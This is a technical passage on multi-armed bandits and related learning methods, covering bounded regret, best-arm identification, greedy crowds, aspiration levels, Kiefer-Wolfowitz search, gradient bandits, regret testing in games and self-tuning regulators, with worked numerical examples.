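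A chooser that keeps regret low on every possible problem therefore can't have estimates that stay wrong forever. It must keep trying every option that might still be the best, and an average over an endless series of trials approaches the truth. The greedy rule can leave an estimate wrong forever, but then it picks the best option only by luck. To be certain of picking the best option while its estimates stay wrong forever, a chooser must know something more about the payoffs from the beginning.

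### Knowledge that allows trials to stop

*Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) shows that knowing the top payoff and the gap below it is enough to keep regret bounded. Suppose the chooser knows that the better of A and B succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but not which is which. The chooser sets a threshold halfway between, at 0.55, and tries each option once. From then on, the chooser takes the option with the higher average if that average is above 0.55, and otherwise tries both again.

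The threshold allows the chooser to judge an option by its own record alone. If the chooser has settled on B by mistake, B's average will fall below the threshold towards 0.5, and the chooser will go back to A. If the chooser has settled on A, its average will approach 0.6 and eventually stay above 0.55, after which the chooser never tries B again. The paper's limit on the regret, rescaled for options that succeed or fail, is about 40 successes, however many rounds there are. Without knowing the threshold, even the best rules lose about 45 successes over 10,000 rounds, and the loss keeps growing.

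With two options, a chooser who has worked out that A is better can infer that B pays 0.5, even if B's recorded average is different. Bubeck and colleagues give a second rule for any number of options, which requires knowing only the top payoff and a minimum size for the gap. The chooser takes the option with the highest average if it is close enough to the top payoff, and otherwise picks at random, favouring the options that come closest. Regret again stays below a fixed limit. Unlike in the two-option case, the chooser learns that the other options fall short by at least the minimum gap, but not by how much, and their recorded averages can stay wrong forever.

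If the chooser knows only the gap between the options, regret has to grow with $\ln T$. When the options are known to differ by 0.1, for example, a steady average of 0.6 from A is consistent with B paying 0.5 or 0.7, and only trials of B can show which. If the chooser knows only the top payoff, regret can stay bounded, as Lai and Robbins showed in 1984, because the chooser can recognise an option that reaches it. But if the top payoff is 0.6, an option that has averaged 0.59 might be the best or might fall just short, and without the gap the chooser doesn't know where to put the threshold. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for any rule and any number of rounds $T$, there is a problem with some gap $\Delta$ on which regret is at least $\ln(T/139)/(2\Delta)$. The fixed limit on regret therefore can't be proportional to $1/\Delta$, although it is when the chooser also knows the gap.

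The knowledge also has to be correct. A chooser who wrongly believes that the top payoff is 0.5 and the gap 0.1 will set the threshold at 0.45. After an unlucky start, B's average may stay above 0.45 forever, so the chooser never returns to A.

Other kinds of knowledge can also make the problem easy. Slivkins and colleagues consider a chooser who knows that the true payoff function is one of a finite number of possibilities. They show that the greedy rule's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds exactly when a condition they call partial identifiability holds. Under that condition, almost any other rule also achieves this, so the chooser has little need to explore deliberately.

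### Finding the best option and stopping

A clinic that tests treatments before recommending one may care more about the recommendation than about results during the test. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), measure success by simple regret, the expected shortfall of the option recommended at the end. They prove that the less a rule loses during the trials, the larger the simple regret it risks afterwards. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the relation as $r_n \ge e^{-CR_n}$, where $r_n$ is the simple regret after $n$ trials, $R_n$ is the regret during them and $C$ is a constant. If $R_n$ grows only as fast as $\ln n$, the simple regret cannot fall faster than a negative power of $n$.

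Dividing the trials evenly does far better on this measure. After 5,000 trials each of A and B, the chance that B has the higher average is below 1 in $10^{22}$, but this split yields 500 fewer successes than always choosing A. A low-regret rule yields only about 45 fewer. In *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) note that under such a rule the chance of a wrong recommendation falls no faster than $1/T$. Thousands of extra trials of A do little to reduce it, because the comparison also depends on the few hundred trials of B.

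Zhong and colleagues showed that the more strictly a rule limits its chance of error, the more regret it must incur on some problems. Suppose a rule must limit the chance of error to one in a million for every pair of options whose success rates differ by at least 0.1. Their theorem implies that for some such pair its regret is at least 15, and that each further tenfold cut in the chance of error adds about 3 to this minimum. They also designed a version of upper confidence bounds with adjustable margins. Narrowing the margins reduces regret but raises the chance of error, so no single setting is best for both. In tests on film ratings and cancer-drug data, their method found the best option in fewer trials and with less regret than an earlier adjustable method, although the earlier method was designed for a different problem, in which the chooser decides when to stop.

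*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) reports that a rule with the best possible regret can also achieve the best possible simple regret, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns the worst case, where the gap is whatever size makes the problem hardest for the given number of trials. In that case, no rule can make simple regret fall faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, and a low-regret chooser can match that rate by recommending the option it took in a randomly selected past round. On a particular problem with a clear gap, dividing trials more evenly gives a much more reliable recommendation. The paper also shows that low regret conflicts, even in the worst case, with identifying the variables that directly affect the payoff. If a chooser is to identify them as reliably as uniform sampling would, its regret must grow in proportion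 to the number of rounds.

#### How many trials certainty takes

Garivier and Kaufmann study a chooser who wants to stop as soon as the chance of naming the wrong option is below a chosen level. They calculate the ideal share of trials for each option, and every option gets some. The shares for A and B are almost equal, at 50.2 and 49.8 per cent. Three options with success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 get about 39, 42 and 19 per cent, so the second-best option gets more trials than the best. If the chooser accepts a 1 per cent chance of error, distinguishing A from B takes at least 890 trials on average. About 443 of these go to B, which produces about 44 fewer successes than giving them to A would.

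The ideal shares depend on the true payoffs, which the chooser doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, therefore works from the current averages:

1. Calculate the shares that would be ideal if the current averages were correct.
2. Try the option that is furthest behind its share, but give extra trials to any option that the chooser has badly neglected.
3. Stop when a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well different rankings explain the record, gives strong enough evidence for the leading option.

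Without the extra trials in the second step, a bad early estimate can reduce an option's share so much that the chooser never collects the evidence to correct it. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) keeps this safeguard when extending the method to problems where several options tie for best. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) extends the method to choosers who see further information after each choice. It proves that its stopping test keeps the chance of error below the chosen level however the chooser divides the trials, so a poor division only delays the answer.

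Identifying the best option with the least lost payoff takes many more trials than identifying it as fast as possible. Yang and colleagues ask how little payoff a chooser can lose while reaching a given level of confidence. For a 1 per cent chance of error, their bound for A and B is about 220 trials of B and a loss of 22 successes, half the loss of the fastest method. The chooser saves trials of B by measuring A very precisely, and trials of A lose no payoff because A is the best option. As the permitted chance of error, $\delta$, shrinks, the total number of trials grows faster than $\ln(1/\delta)$ for the method that loses the least, but only in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$ for the fastest method. The smallest achievable loss involves the same constant as Lai and Robbins's bound.

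The estimates stop improving once the trials stop. In the fastest method, both then have a standard error of about 0.02. A chooser who uses the winner forever has the right option with 99 per cent probability, but the estimate for the other option stays wrong. The 1 per cent chance of error loses an average of 0.001 successes per round, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. A low-regret rule that never stops exploring would lose about 70 over the same period. To do well, a chooser who tests and then commits must require more certainty when more rounds lie ahead. Even then, *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) notes that such strategies can fail to reach the lowest possible regret.

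In practice, the number of trials is often fixed, rather than the required level of confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that finding the best option is no harder in the first case than in the second, apart from logarithmic factors. A chooser may also be able to learn a testing procedure instead of deriving one. For *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) trained transformers, the neural networks behind language models, on many simulated problems. The networks learned to select trials and identify the best option, and in one version also to decide when to stop. Without further training, they performed about as well on new problems as methods designed for each kind of problem.

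Finding a good option quickly can make low regret impossible. In the earlier example with 100 numbered options, one trial revealed the winner with little regret. But *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) constructs problems in which the informative options have low payoffs and the chooser must try them many times. In these problems, any method that finds a nearly best option in the fewest trials has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

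#### Paying for accurate estimates

A chooser may want accurate estimates of every option as well as a good payoff. The designer of an educational game, for example, may want to know how well each teaching method works without driving players away. *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues, 2017) weights average payoff by $w$ and estimation error by $1-w$, and finds the division of trials with the best combined score. For A and B, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 reduces B's share of trials from about 50 per cent to 46, 24 and 5 per cent.

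The paper shows that a simple adaptation of upper confidence bounds, which uses optimistic values for how much the payoffs vary, does badly at this task. If an option happens to look steady at first, the chooser tries it too seldom to discover that it isn't. The paper's method forces a trial of any option with fewer than about $\sqrt t$ trials by round $t$. Each option therefore gets at least about 100 trials by round 10,000 and 1,000 by round one million, so the forced trials alone eventually outnumber the trials of B under a low-regret rule.

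### A crowd that shares one record

Customers who read reviews before choosing a product resemble a single bandit chooser, except that each customer chooses only once and has no reason to explore for the benefit of others. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a sequence of people choosing between two options. Each person sees all earlier choices and payoffs, plus $N_0$ initial trials of each option. If everyone picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, the crowd follows the greedy rule.

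Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the gap between the options is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the chance that nobody in such a crowd ever chooses the better option is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Quadrupling the initial trials may therefore only halve the risk. The familiar way for the crowd to fail, in which every initial trial of the better option fails, is much less likely. With 25 initial trials and a success rate of 0.6, its chance is only about 1 in 10 billion. But the better option doesn't need to fail every time, because a moderately unlucky start can leave its average just below a level that the other option's average then always stays above. For wider gaps, the proven lower bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially with $N_0\Delta^2$.

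The result also holds when people don't use exact averages. The paper allows each person to value an option anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average, where $n$ is the number of trials on record and $\eta$ sets the width of the range. Some people may be optimistic, while others are pessimistic or swayed by recent reviews. If $\eta$ stays fixed as the crowd grows, the chance that everyone chooses the worse option stays above a positive minimum, which shrinks exponentially as $\eta$ increases. If people are pessimistic, to any degree, the minimum is similar to the greedy crowd's. UCB1 avoids this failure because its margin contains $\ln t$, so it keeps widening for an option that nobody tries.

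A few optimists can help everyone, because they try the neglected option for their own reasons and everyone else sees the results. If all $T$ people in a crowd are optimists, meaning they value options at the top of the range, total regret is at most about $Te^{-c\eta} + \eta$, for some constant $c$ that depends on the problem. If only a fraction $q$ are optimists, the second term becomes $\eta/q$, while the first keeps the same form. With one optimist in ten, the regret from exploring is at most about ten times as high, but the crowd gets similar protection against settling on the worse option.

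Differences in people's circumstances can have a similar effect. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a greedy crowd does well if people's circumstances vary enough and payoffs depend linearly on those circumstances. Some people then have good reason to choose each option, and others can learn from their results. How people share results also matters. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues describe work by Bala and Goyal in which greedy learners who could fail alone find the best option together under some patterns of communication but not others. They add that a learner whose method would succeed in isolation may fail in some groups.

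## Improving the choice without building a payoff function

A chooser who uses upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling judges each option by its estimated payoff. Other methods use payoffs to improve choices more directly. The chooser may compare options with a target, move a price in whichever direction brings in more money, or shift probability towards options that have just given high payoffs. These methods differ in how much the chooser must know about the payoffs and how reliably they find the best option.

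### Measuring options against an aspiration

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study a chooser with an aspiration level, a payoff it hopes to reach. The chooser adds up how far each option's past payoffs lie above or below the current aspiration, and takes the option with the highest total. If the chooser has tried option $a$ $n_t(a)$ times before round $t$, with an average payoff of $\bar x_t(a)$, and the aspiration is $H_t$, the option's score is

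$$n_t(a)\,\bigl(\bar x_t(a) - H_t\bigr).$$

An untried option scores 0. If the aspiration is higher than every option's payoff, each trial lowers the tried option's score, so the chooser keeps switching.

Suppose one option always pays 3, another always pays 5, and the aspiration stays at 10. Each trial of the worse option lowers its score by 7, and each trial of the better one lowers its score by 5. The scores stay close together only if the chooser takes the worse option 5 times for every 7 times it takes the better one. After 12 rounds, both scores are −35 and the average payoff is 4.17, barely more than the 4 from alternating.

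Now let the aspiration move part of the way towards the best average so far in each round:

$$H_t = \alpha H_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\max_a \bar x_t(a).$$

If $\alpha = 0.9$, the aspiration starts at 10 and the chooser tries the worse option first, the chooser takes that option only in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 11. As the aspiration drops towards 5, the better option's score rises towards 0. The worse option falls short of the aspiration by at least 2 on each of its four trials, so its score stays below −8.

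Gilboa and Schmeidler call an aspiration realistic if it adapts in this way. They call it ambitious if it starts high or if the chooser raises it from time to time, and they prove a theorem for each kind of ambition. Both theorems allow random payoffs if each option's payoffs have a finite average and variance.

- **High start.** For any given payoff distributions and any permitted chance of failure, there is a starting aspiration high enough that the share of rounds going to the best options tends to 1, except with that chance. Any higher start works too.
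- **Repeated rises.** In certain rounds, which never stop but become ever rarer, the chooser sets the aspiration a fixed amount above the best average so far. The share of rounds going to the best options then tends to 1 with probability 1, whatever the distributions and the starting aspiration.

A realistic chooser without ambition can get stuck on the worse option immediately. If the aspiration starts at 2 and the chooser happens to try the option paying 3 first, that option scores above 0 and the untried one stays at 0, so the chooser never tries the better one. Without realism, an ambitious chooser picks almost at random. If the aspiration stays at 1,000, both options are almost equally disappointing, and the chooser picks the worse one in 49.95 per cent of rounds.

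#### How much this chooser knows

Gilboa and Schmeidler describe their chooser as "unaware of the payoff distributions", and it starts without any beliefs about them. But it keeps an average payoff for every option, because it needs the best average so far to set its aspiration. It differs from a greedy chooser in how it uses these averages.

Gilboa and Schmeidler defend using totals for the choice and averages for the aspiration, which may look inconsistent, with the example of someone who recommends the best restaurant in town to a visitor but eats elsewhere that evening because they ate at the best one the day before. They also note that using the same measure for both purposes doesn't seem to guarantee the best choice in the long run. A chooser who used only averages might never retry an option that had started badly, and if they used only totals, the aspiration might never settle.

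The theorem with repeated rises also requires a lot of sampling. Take the same two options, with a starting aspiration of 2, a first trial of the worse option, and rises to 1 above the best average in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the first 1,000 rounds the chooser takes the worse option 47 times, including 15 times in a row from round 512. By that round it has tried the better option 479 times, and with the aspiration 1 above that option's payoff, the option's score is −479. The worse option has had only 32 trials and scores −96, so the chooser returns to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that under the theorem's conditions the chooser never stops trying any option. Each option's average therefore approaches its true payoff, and the chooser eventually learns the whole payoff function.

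If its aspiration starts high, the chooser can abandon an option, as it did after round 11. If payoffs were random, the average over those four trials could stay wrong forever. But the required starting aspiration depends on the payoff distributions, which the chooser doesn't know. As with the threshold rules for bandits, it needs some knowledge of the payoffs in advance to stop sampling safely.

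The rule also needs a short list of options. If there were infinitely many, a chooser with a high aspiration would keep trying new ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest letting the results at one price count towards the scores of similar prices, since a seller who has charged $20 has some idea of what would happen at $20.01. They expect a similar theorem to hold but don't prove one.

### Climbing a curve with a single peak

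Kiefer and Wolfowitz use the similarity between neighbouring options in a simpler way. Their searcher tries one point on each side of its current position and moves towards the side that paid more. If $X_n$ is the position at step $n$ and $Y(x)$ is a noisy payoff at $x$, the next position is

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + a_n\,\frac{Y(X_n + c_n) - Y(X_n - c_n)}{c_n}.$$

The number $c_n$ sets how far apart the two trials are, and $a_n$ sets how strongly the searcher reacts to the difference. Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, list the four original conditions on these numbers:

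$$c_n \to 0, \qquad \sum a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum \frac{a_n^2}{c_n^2} < \infty, \qquad \sum a_n c_n < \infty.$$

The trials must get closer together because a difference across a wide interval can give the wrong slope for the middle. The values of $a_n$ must add up to infinity so that the searcher can reach the peak from any distance. The third condition limits the accumulated noise, which grows when the searcher divides by a small $c_n$. Blum showed in 1954 that the fourth condition is unnecessary. Broadie and colleagues showed that the average squared error can tend to zero without the third condition, as long as $a_n$ tends to zero.

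The shop from the earlier example sells $100 - 5p$ units at price $p$, and its revenue peaks at £500 when the price is £10. If it starts at £6 and uses $a_n = 0.04/n$ and $c_n = n^{-1/6}$, which meet all four conditions, the first four steps without noise are as follows.

| Step | Current price | Prices tried | Revenue at each | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6.00 | £5.00 and £7.00 | £375.00 and £455.00 | £9.20 |
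| 2 | £9.20 | £8.31 and £10.09 | £485.70 and £499.96 | £9.52 |
| 3 | £9.52 | £8.69 and £10.35 | £491.38 and £499.38 | £9.65 |
| 4 | £9.65 | £8.85 and £10.44 | £493.44 and £499.02 | £9.72 |

If revenue at each price varied with a standard deviation of £20, noise would typically shift the first move by about £1.13. By step 100, it would typically shift a move by about 2p, because $a_n$ shrinks faster than $c_n$.

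This searcher never estimates the payoff function. It remembers only its current price and the step number, and it uses each pair of payoffs once, to find their difference. By step 1,000 it is trying prices about 32p above and below its current price. Near the peak, each trial loses about 50p of the possible £500, a small cost for continuing to check the slope. Even a complete record of the sales would mostly describe demand near £10 and give little idea of demand at £20.

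#### What the searcher has to know

The searcher can do without payoff estimates because it relies on assumptions about the shape of the curve. The usual assumptions are that payoffs rise to a single peak and fall beyond it, and that the slope grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the peak. The searcher also needs some idea of how steep the curve is. Broadie and colleagues show what happens when $a_n = 1/n$ doesn't suit the curve. On the very flat curve $-0.001x^2$, a search that starts at 30 reaches only about 28 after a million steps, even without noise. On the steep curve $-x^4$, a search confined to the interval from −50 to 50 bounced between the ends for 9,960 steps before it began to converge. They propose adjusting $a_n$ during the search, increasing it if the searcher moves too little and reducing it if the searcher overshoots the interval.

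A second peak is a more serious problem. Suppose the shop also has 20 wealthy customers who will each buy one unit at any price up to £40. Revenue is now $120p - 5p^2$ for prices up to £20, with a peak of £720 at £12. Above £20 only the wealthy customers buy, and revenue rises from £400 to £800 at £40. With the same step sizes and no noise, a search that starts at £6 settles at £12 without trying a price above £13. The shop earns £80 less than it would at £40, and it can't tell this from the results near £12.

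Venter (1967), in *On Convergence of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Approximation Procedure*, proved that the search reaches the maximum with probability 1 if, among other conditions, the curve is level only at the maximum. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) describe the method as local and mention extensions that add random search to find the highest peak. Adding random search requires more samples than the original method, because the searcher must also sample regions far from its current position.

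#### Finding the peak and learning the curve

How much a searcher saves by looking only for the peak depends on how smooth the curve is and how many variables describe an option. A curve has $\beta$ degrees of smoothness if, near any point, a polynomial of degree below $\beta$ approximates it with an error of at most a constant times the distance from that point to the power $\beta$. *Estimating the Minimizer and the Minimum Value of a Regression Function* (Akhavan, Gogolashvili and Tsybakov, 2022) collects the best possible rates for estimating the lowest point of a curve that has at least two degrees of smoothness and a minimum amount of bend everywhere. Turning the curve upside down gives the same results for a peak.

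If the searcher can choose each point after seeing earlier results, the squared error in the peak's location shrinks like $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, where $n$ is now the number of observations. If the points are scattered at random over the range, it shrinks like $n^{-2(\beta-1)/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables. As before, the payoff lost near a smooth peak is proportional to this squared error. If the whole curve is estimated from scattered points, the typical error shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, and this rate doesn't require a single peak or a minimum bend.

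The table gives the factor by which a thousand times as many observations reduces each error when the curve has three degrees of smoothness.

| | One variable | Ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff lost at the estimated peak, points chosen during the search | 100 | 100 |
| Payoff lost at the estimated peak, scattered points | 52 | 5.6 |
| Error in the payoffs across the whole curve, scattered points | 19 | 3.7 |

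With one variable, finding the peak is easier than learning the whole curve only if the searcher measures success by the payoff lost. When the searcher chooses its points, the error in the peak's location falls by a factor of 10, less than the factor of 19 for the whole curve. With ten variables, looking only for the peak has a much larger advantage, because few scattered points lie near the peak, while a searcher that climbs soon takes nearly all its observations there. The rates leave out constant factors, which can grow with the number of variables.

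*Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum* notes that someone who must choose all the points in advance, knowing nothing about where the peak is, should spread them almost evenly over the range. Choosing points as results come in helps less reliably when the goal is to learn the whole curve rather than find its peak. Castro, Willett and Nowak find in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* that it speeds up learning significantly only in some cases.

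Sometimes a chooser has only a record of scattered observations. *Optimal minimization of an unknown function in a nonparametric multivariate regression model* (Adam, Giulini and Lévy-Leduc, 2026) shows how to do better if only a few of the variables affect the payoff. The method first identifies those variables and then searches for the optimum using them alone. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it reaches the rate possible if the chooser had known the relevant variables from the start. If only one of ten recorded variables matters, the factor of 5.6 in the table would therefore rise to nearly 52.

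### Shifting the probabilities of choice

For a fixed list of options with no natural order, there is no slope to follow from one option to the next. But the chooser can still climb by making small changes to the probability of taking each option. This is the gradient bandit, the one-step case of the policy-gradient methods that reinforcement learning uses for longer tasks. The chooser has a preference number $\theta(a)$ for each option and takes option $a$ with probability

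$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

After taking option $a$ and receiving payoff $R$, the chooser changes the preferences as follows, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R, \qquad \theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) - \eta\,\pi(b)\,R \quad \text{for every other } b.$$

Options A and B again have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and both preferences start at 0. If the chooser takes A and it succeeds, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of taking A rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the chooser then takes B and it succeeds, each preference moves by 0.73 in the other direction, and the probability of taking A falls to 0.39. The second success has a larger effect because B was the less likely choice. A failure has a payoff of 0 and leaves the preferences unchanged.

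These larger changes make up for the fact that an unlikely option gets fewer trials. When the chooser takes A, the difference between the preferences rises by $2\eta\,\pi(B)R$, and when it takes B, the difference falls by $2\eta\,\pi(A)R$. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives an average change of

$$2\eta\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

This is always positive when A is better, so on average the preferences move the right way, even after a run of bad luck.

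The preferences are not payoff estimates. Adding 1,000 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Each update also leaves their sum unchanged, so preferences that start at 0 always add up to 0, whatever the payoffs are. To take A with probability 0.99, the chooser needs preferences of about 2.3 and −2.3, which are far from the payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5. As the probability of taking A approaches 1, the preferences move apart without limit. To reduce noise, some versions subtract from $R$ the average of all payoffs so far. That average is a payoff figure, but it combines all the options and doesn't show the payoff of any one of them.

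#### Why the gradient bandit finds the best option

Earlier proofs that the gradient bandit reaches the best option required a learning rate that was very small or shrank over time. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, proved that with any constant learning rate, the probability of taking the best option tends to 1 with probability 1, provided that payoffs stay within fixed limits and no two options have the same true average.

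The proof starts by showing that the chooser can't take just one option from some point on. As $\pi(a)$ approaches 1, the factor $1-\pi(a)$ makes each further increase in the preference for $a$ smaller. Even if the chooser took only option $a$, the combined probability of the others could shrink no faster than about $1/t$. Probabilities of $1/t$ add up to infinity, so the chooser is certain to take something else eventually. At least two options therefore get infinitely many trials, whereas a greedy chooser can settle on one option and never try the others again.

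The proof must still rule out a chooser that keeps trying two or more inferior options but abandons the best. The worst option still in use would eventually have a lower payoff than the chooser's average, so its preference would tend to fall and would stay below some ceiling. The best option's preference would change little after the chooser abandoned it, and would stay above some floor. The worst option's probability could then never exceed a fixed multiple of the best option's. But if the chooser takes one option infinitely often and another only finitely often, the ratio of the first's probability to the second's must grow without limit, so this case is impossible. Given that the best option gets trials forever, a similar argument eliminates the others, starting with the worst. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every inferior option gets trials forever, so even a chooser that kept a separate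 record of averages might not learn every option's payoff.

Convergence can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues simulated four options with true averages of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. They did ten runs of a million rounds at each of four learning rates. Every run at rates of 1 and 10 quickly approached the best option, but one run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 were still far from it at the end. A high rate can make the chooser almost certain to pick an inferior option after a few payoffs, and the updates then become tiny. Among the runs that found the best option, those with higher rates settled on it faster. An earlier guarantee would have required a rate below about 0.00007 for this problem.

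This also explains how a method can be sure to converge and still have high regret. Mei and colleagues prove that the average shortfall falls at least as fast as $\ln T/T$ after a period of unknown length, but a few runs in which that period is very long can dominate the average over many runs. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a 2025 result that regret can fail to be logarithmic when the learning rate is larger than the gap between the best option and the next. In a continuous-time model, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds convergence at every fixed learning rate but a guarantee of logarithmic regret only at small ones.

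*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a bound for the ordinary version that plays in rounds. With $k$ options and $n$ rounds, regret is at most of the order of $k\ln k\ln n/\eta$ if the learning rate $\eta$ is at most of the order of $\Delta_{\min}^2/(\Delta_{\max}\ln n)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps between the best option and the others. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing". Choosing a rate with this guarantee requires knowing something about the gaps, even though the method never has to estimate them.

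### Players who see only their own payoffs

In a game, an option's payoff depends on what the other players do, and they may be learning too, so a player has no fixed best option to find. The usual goal is an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. At an equilibrium, all the players may still get lower payoffs than they would by cooperating.

In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2001), Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received. Their procedure is a version of regret matching, in which a player usually repeats its last action but sometimes switches to another, with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned by using that action instead. The player can't see what the others did, so it has to estimate that difference from its own payoffs.

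If all players follow the procedure, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on each other, as when two drivers at a crossing take turns. No player would gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. Even as the frequencies approach this set, the players' behaviour may never settle down from round to round.

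Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, obtain a result about behaviour in individual rounds. Each player follows these steps:

1. Choose a strategy, meaning a probability for each action, and use it for a "day" of many rounds.
2. In a small, randomly selected share of those rounds, ignore the strategy and pick an action at random.
3. At the end of the day, compare the average payoff from the ordinary rounds with the average for each action in the random ones.
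4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, draw a new strategy at random from the full range. Otherwise keep the old one.

The random draws eventually bring both players close to an equilibrium at the same time, though neither knows it. An unlucky day can make either of them leave, but players near an equilibrium usually see no reason to change, so they stay much longer than they took to get there. Foster and Young prove that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour is nearly an equilibrium with high probability at any sufficiently late time. Germano and Lugosi modified the method so that behaviour converges to an equilibrium with probability 1, including in games with more players.

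Players in regret testing do estimate payoffs, but they use each set of averages for only one day. The averages measure how well each action does against the opponent's current strategy, so they become out of date when the opponent changes it. A player never learns how its payoffs depend on the opponent's actions, and doesn't need to know that there is an opponent.

The method can be extremely slow with the settings Foster and Young give as sufficient for their theorem. Suppose each player has two actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is that, with probability at least 0.9, neither player could gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy. Even with the most favourable settings the theorem allows, each day must last about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ rounds, or about 21 years at a billion rounds per second. The players may need many days to find an equilibrium. The proof uses cautious bounds,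 so play may settle much sooner in practice.

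## Acting on a fitted model of payoffs

A seller who assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises needs only two numbers, the line's height and slope, to predict revenue at every price. Sales at £8 and £10 then help to predict sales at £12, so the seller doesn't have to try each price. This seller can learn from all the sales recorded so far, unlike a searcher who climbs a curve.

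Under certainty equivalence, the seller repeatedly fits the line, charges the price that looks best and observes the new sales. The seller never sets a price in order to learn from it, so Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, ask whether learning "takes care of itself."

Each action depends on the latest fit, which in turn depends on the actions already taken. If the actions settle down, nearly all the new data come from around a single action. Many different models can fit such data equally well, so the chooser may settle on a false one. This lowers the chooser's payoff only if the false model leads to a different action than the true one would.

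### False estimates that give the right control

Suppose a controller wants to keep a machine's output near zero. The next output is 0.8 times the present output plus 2 times the control, plus a random shock:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + 2\,u_t + e_{t+1}.$$

The best control cancels everything except the shock, so it is −0.4 times the present output. The control gain, 0.4, is 0.8 divided by 2. A controller that doesn't know the values 0.8 and 2 can estimate them as $a$ and $b$ and use a gain of $a/b$. If it estimates $a$ as 0.4 and $b$ as 1, both estimates are half the true values, but the gain is still 0.4.

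More data from the same loop won't correct these estimates. While the gain is 0.4, the control is always −0.4 times the output, so the two never vary separately. Any two estimates with a ratio of 0.4 correctly predict that the next output will average zero. Errors that change the gain do show up in the data. With estimates of 0.6 and 1, the gain is 0.6 and the predicted average is again zero, but the next output actually averages −0.4 times the present one. The next fit will take this mismatch into account.

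Engineers call a controller of this kind a self-tuning regulator. In *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973, reprinted in 2001), Åström and Wittenmark analysed one that fits its model by least squares. They proved that if the estimates converge, the regulator applies the same control as one that knew the system and minimised the variance of the output. They found this somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimates are biased.

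*Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) explains the result with a simple case. Suppose half of each shock carries over into the next output, which adds $0.5\,e_t$ to the equation above. Under the best control, each output consists only of the latest shock. The control must therefore cancel 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 times the present output, so the best gain is 1.3/2 = 0.65. The regulator's model leaves out the carry-over and wrongly fixes the effect of the control at 1. The regulator estimates only $a$, which it also uses as its gain.

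Least squares sets $a$ so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with earlier outputs. The regulator always acts to make the predicted output zero, so each prediction error is the next output. The estimate can therefore settle only where successive outputs are uncorrelated. This happens at gains of 0.65 and 1.4, but at 1.4 the output swings more and more widely. If the loop settles and stays stable, the estimate must be 0.65, which is too low as an estimate of the true value, 0.8, but is exactly the right gain. Åström lists paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker among the early applications. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of code.

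Åström and Wittenmark assumed that the estimates converge. Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985), in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, proved convergence for a regulator that corrects its estimates a little after each output. As Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) summarise the result in *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true values, and the control becomes optimal because it depends only on the ratios between the estimates.

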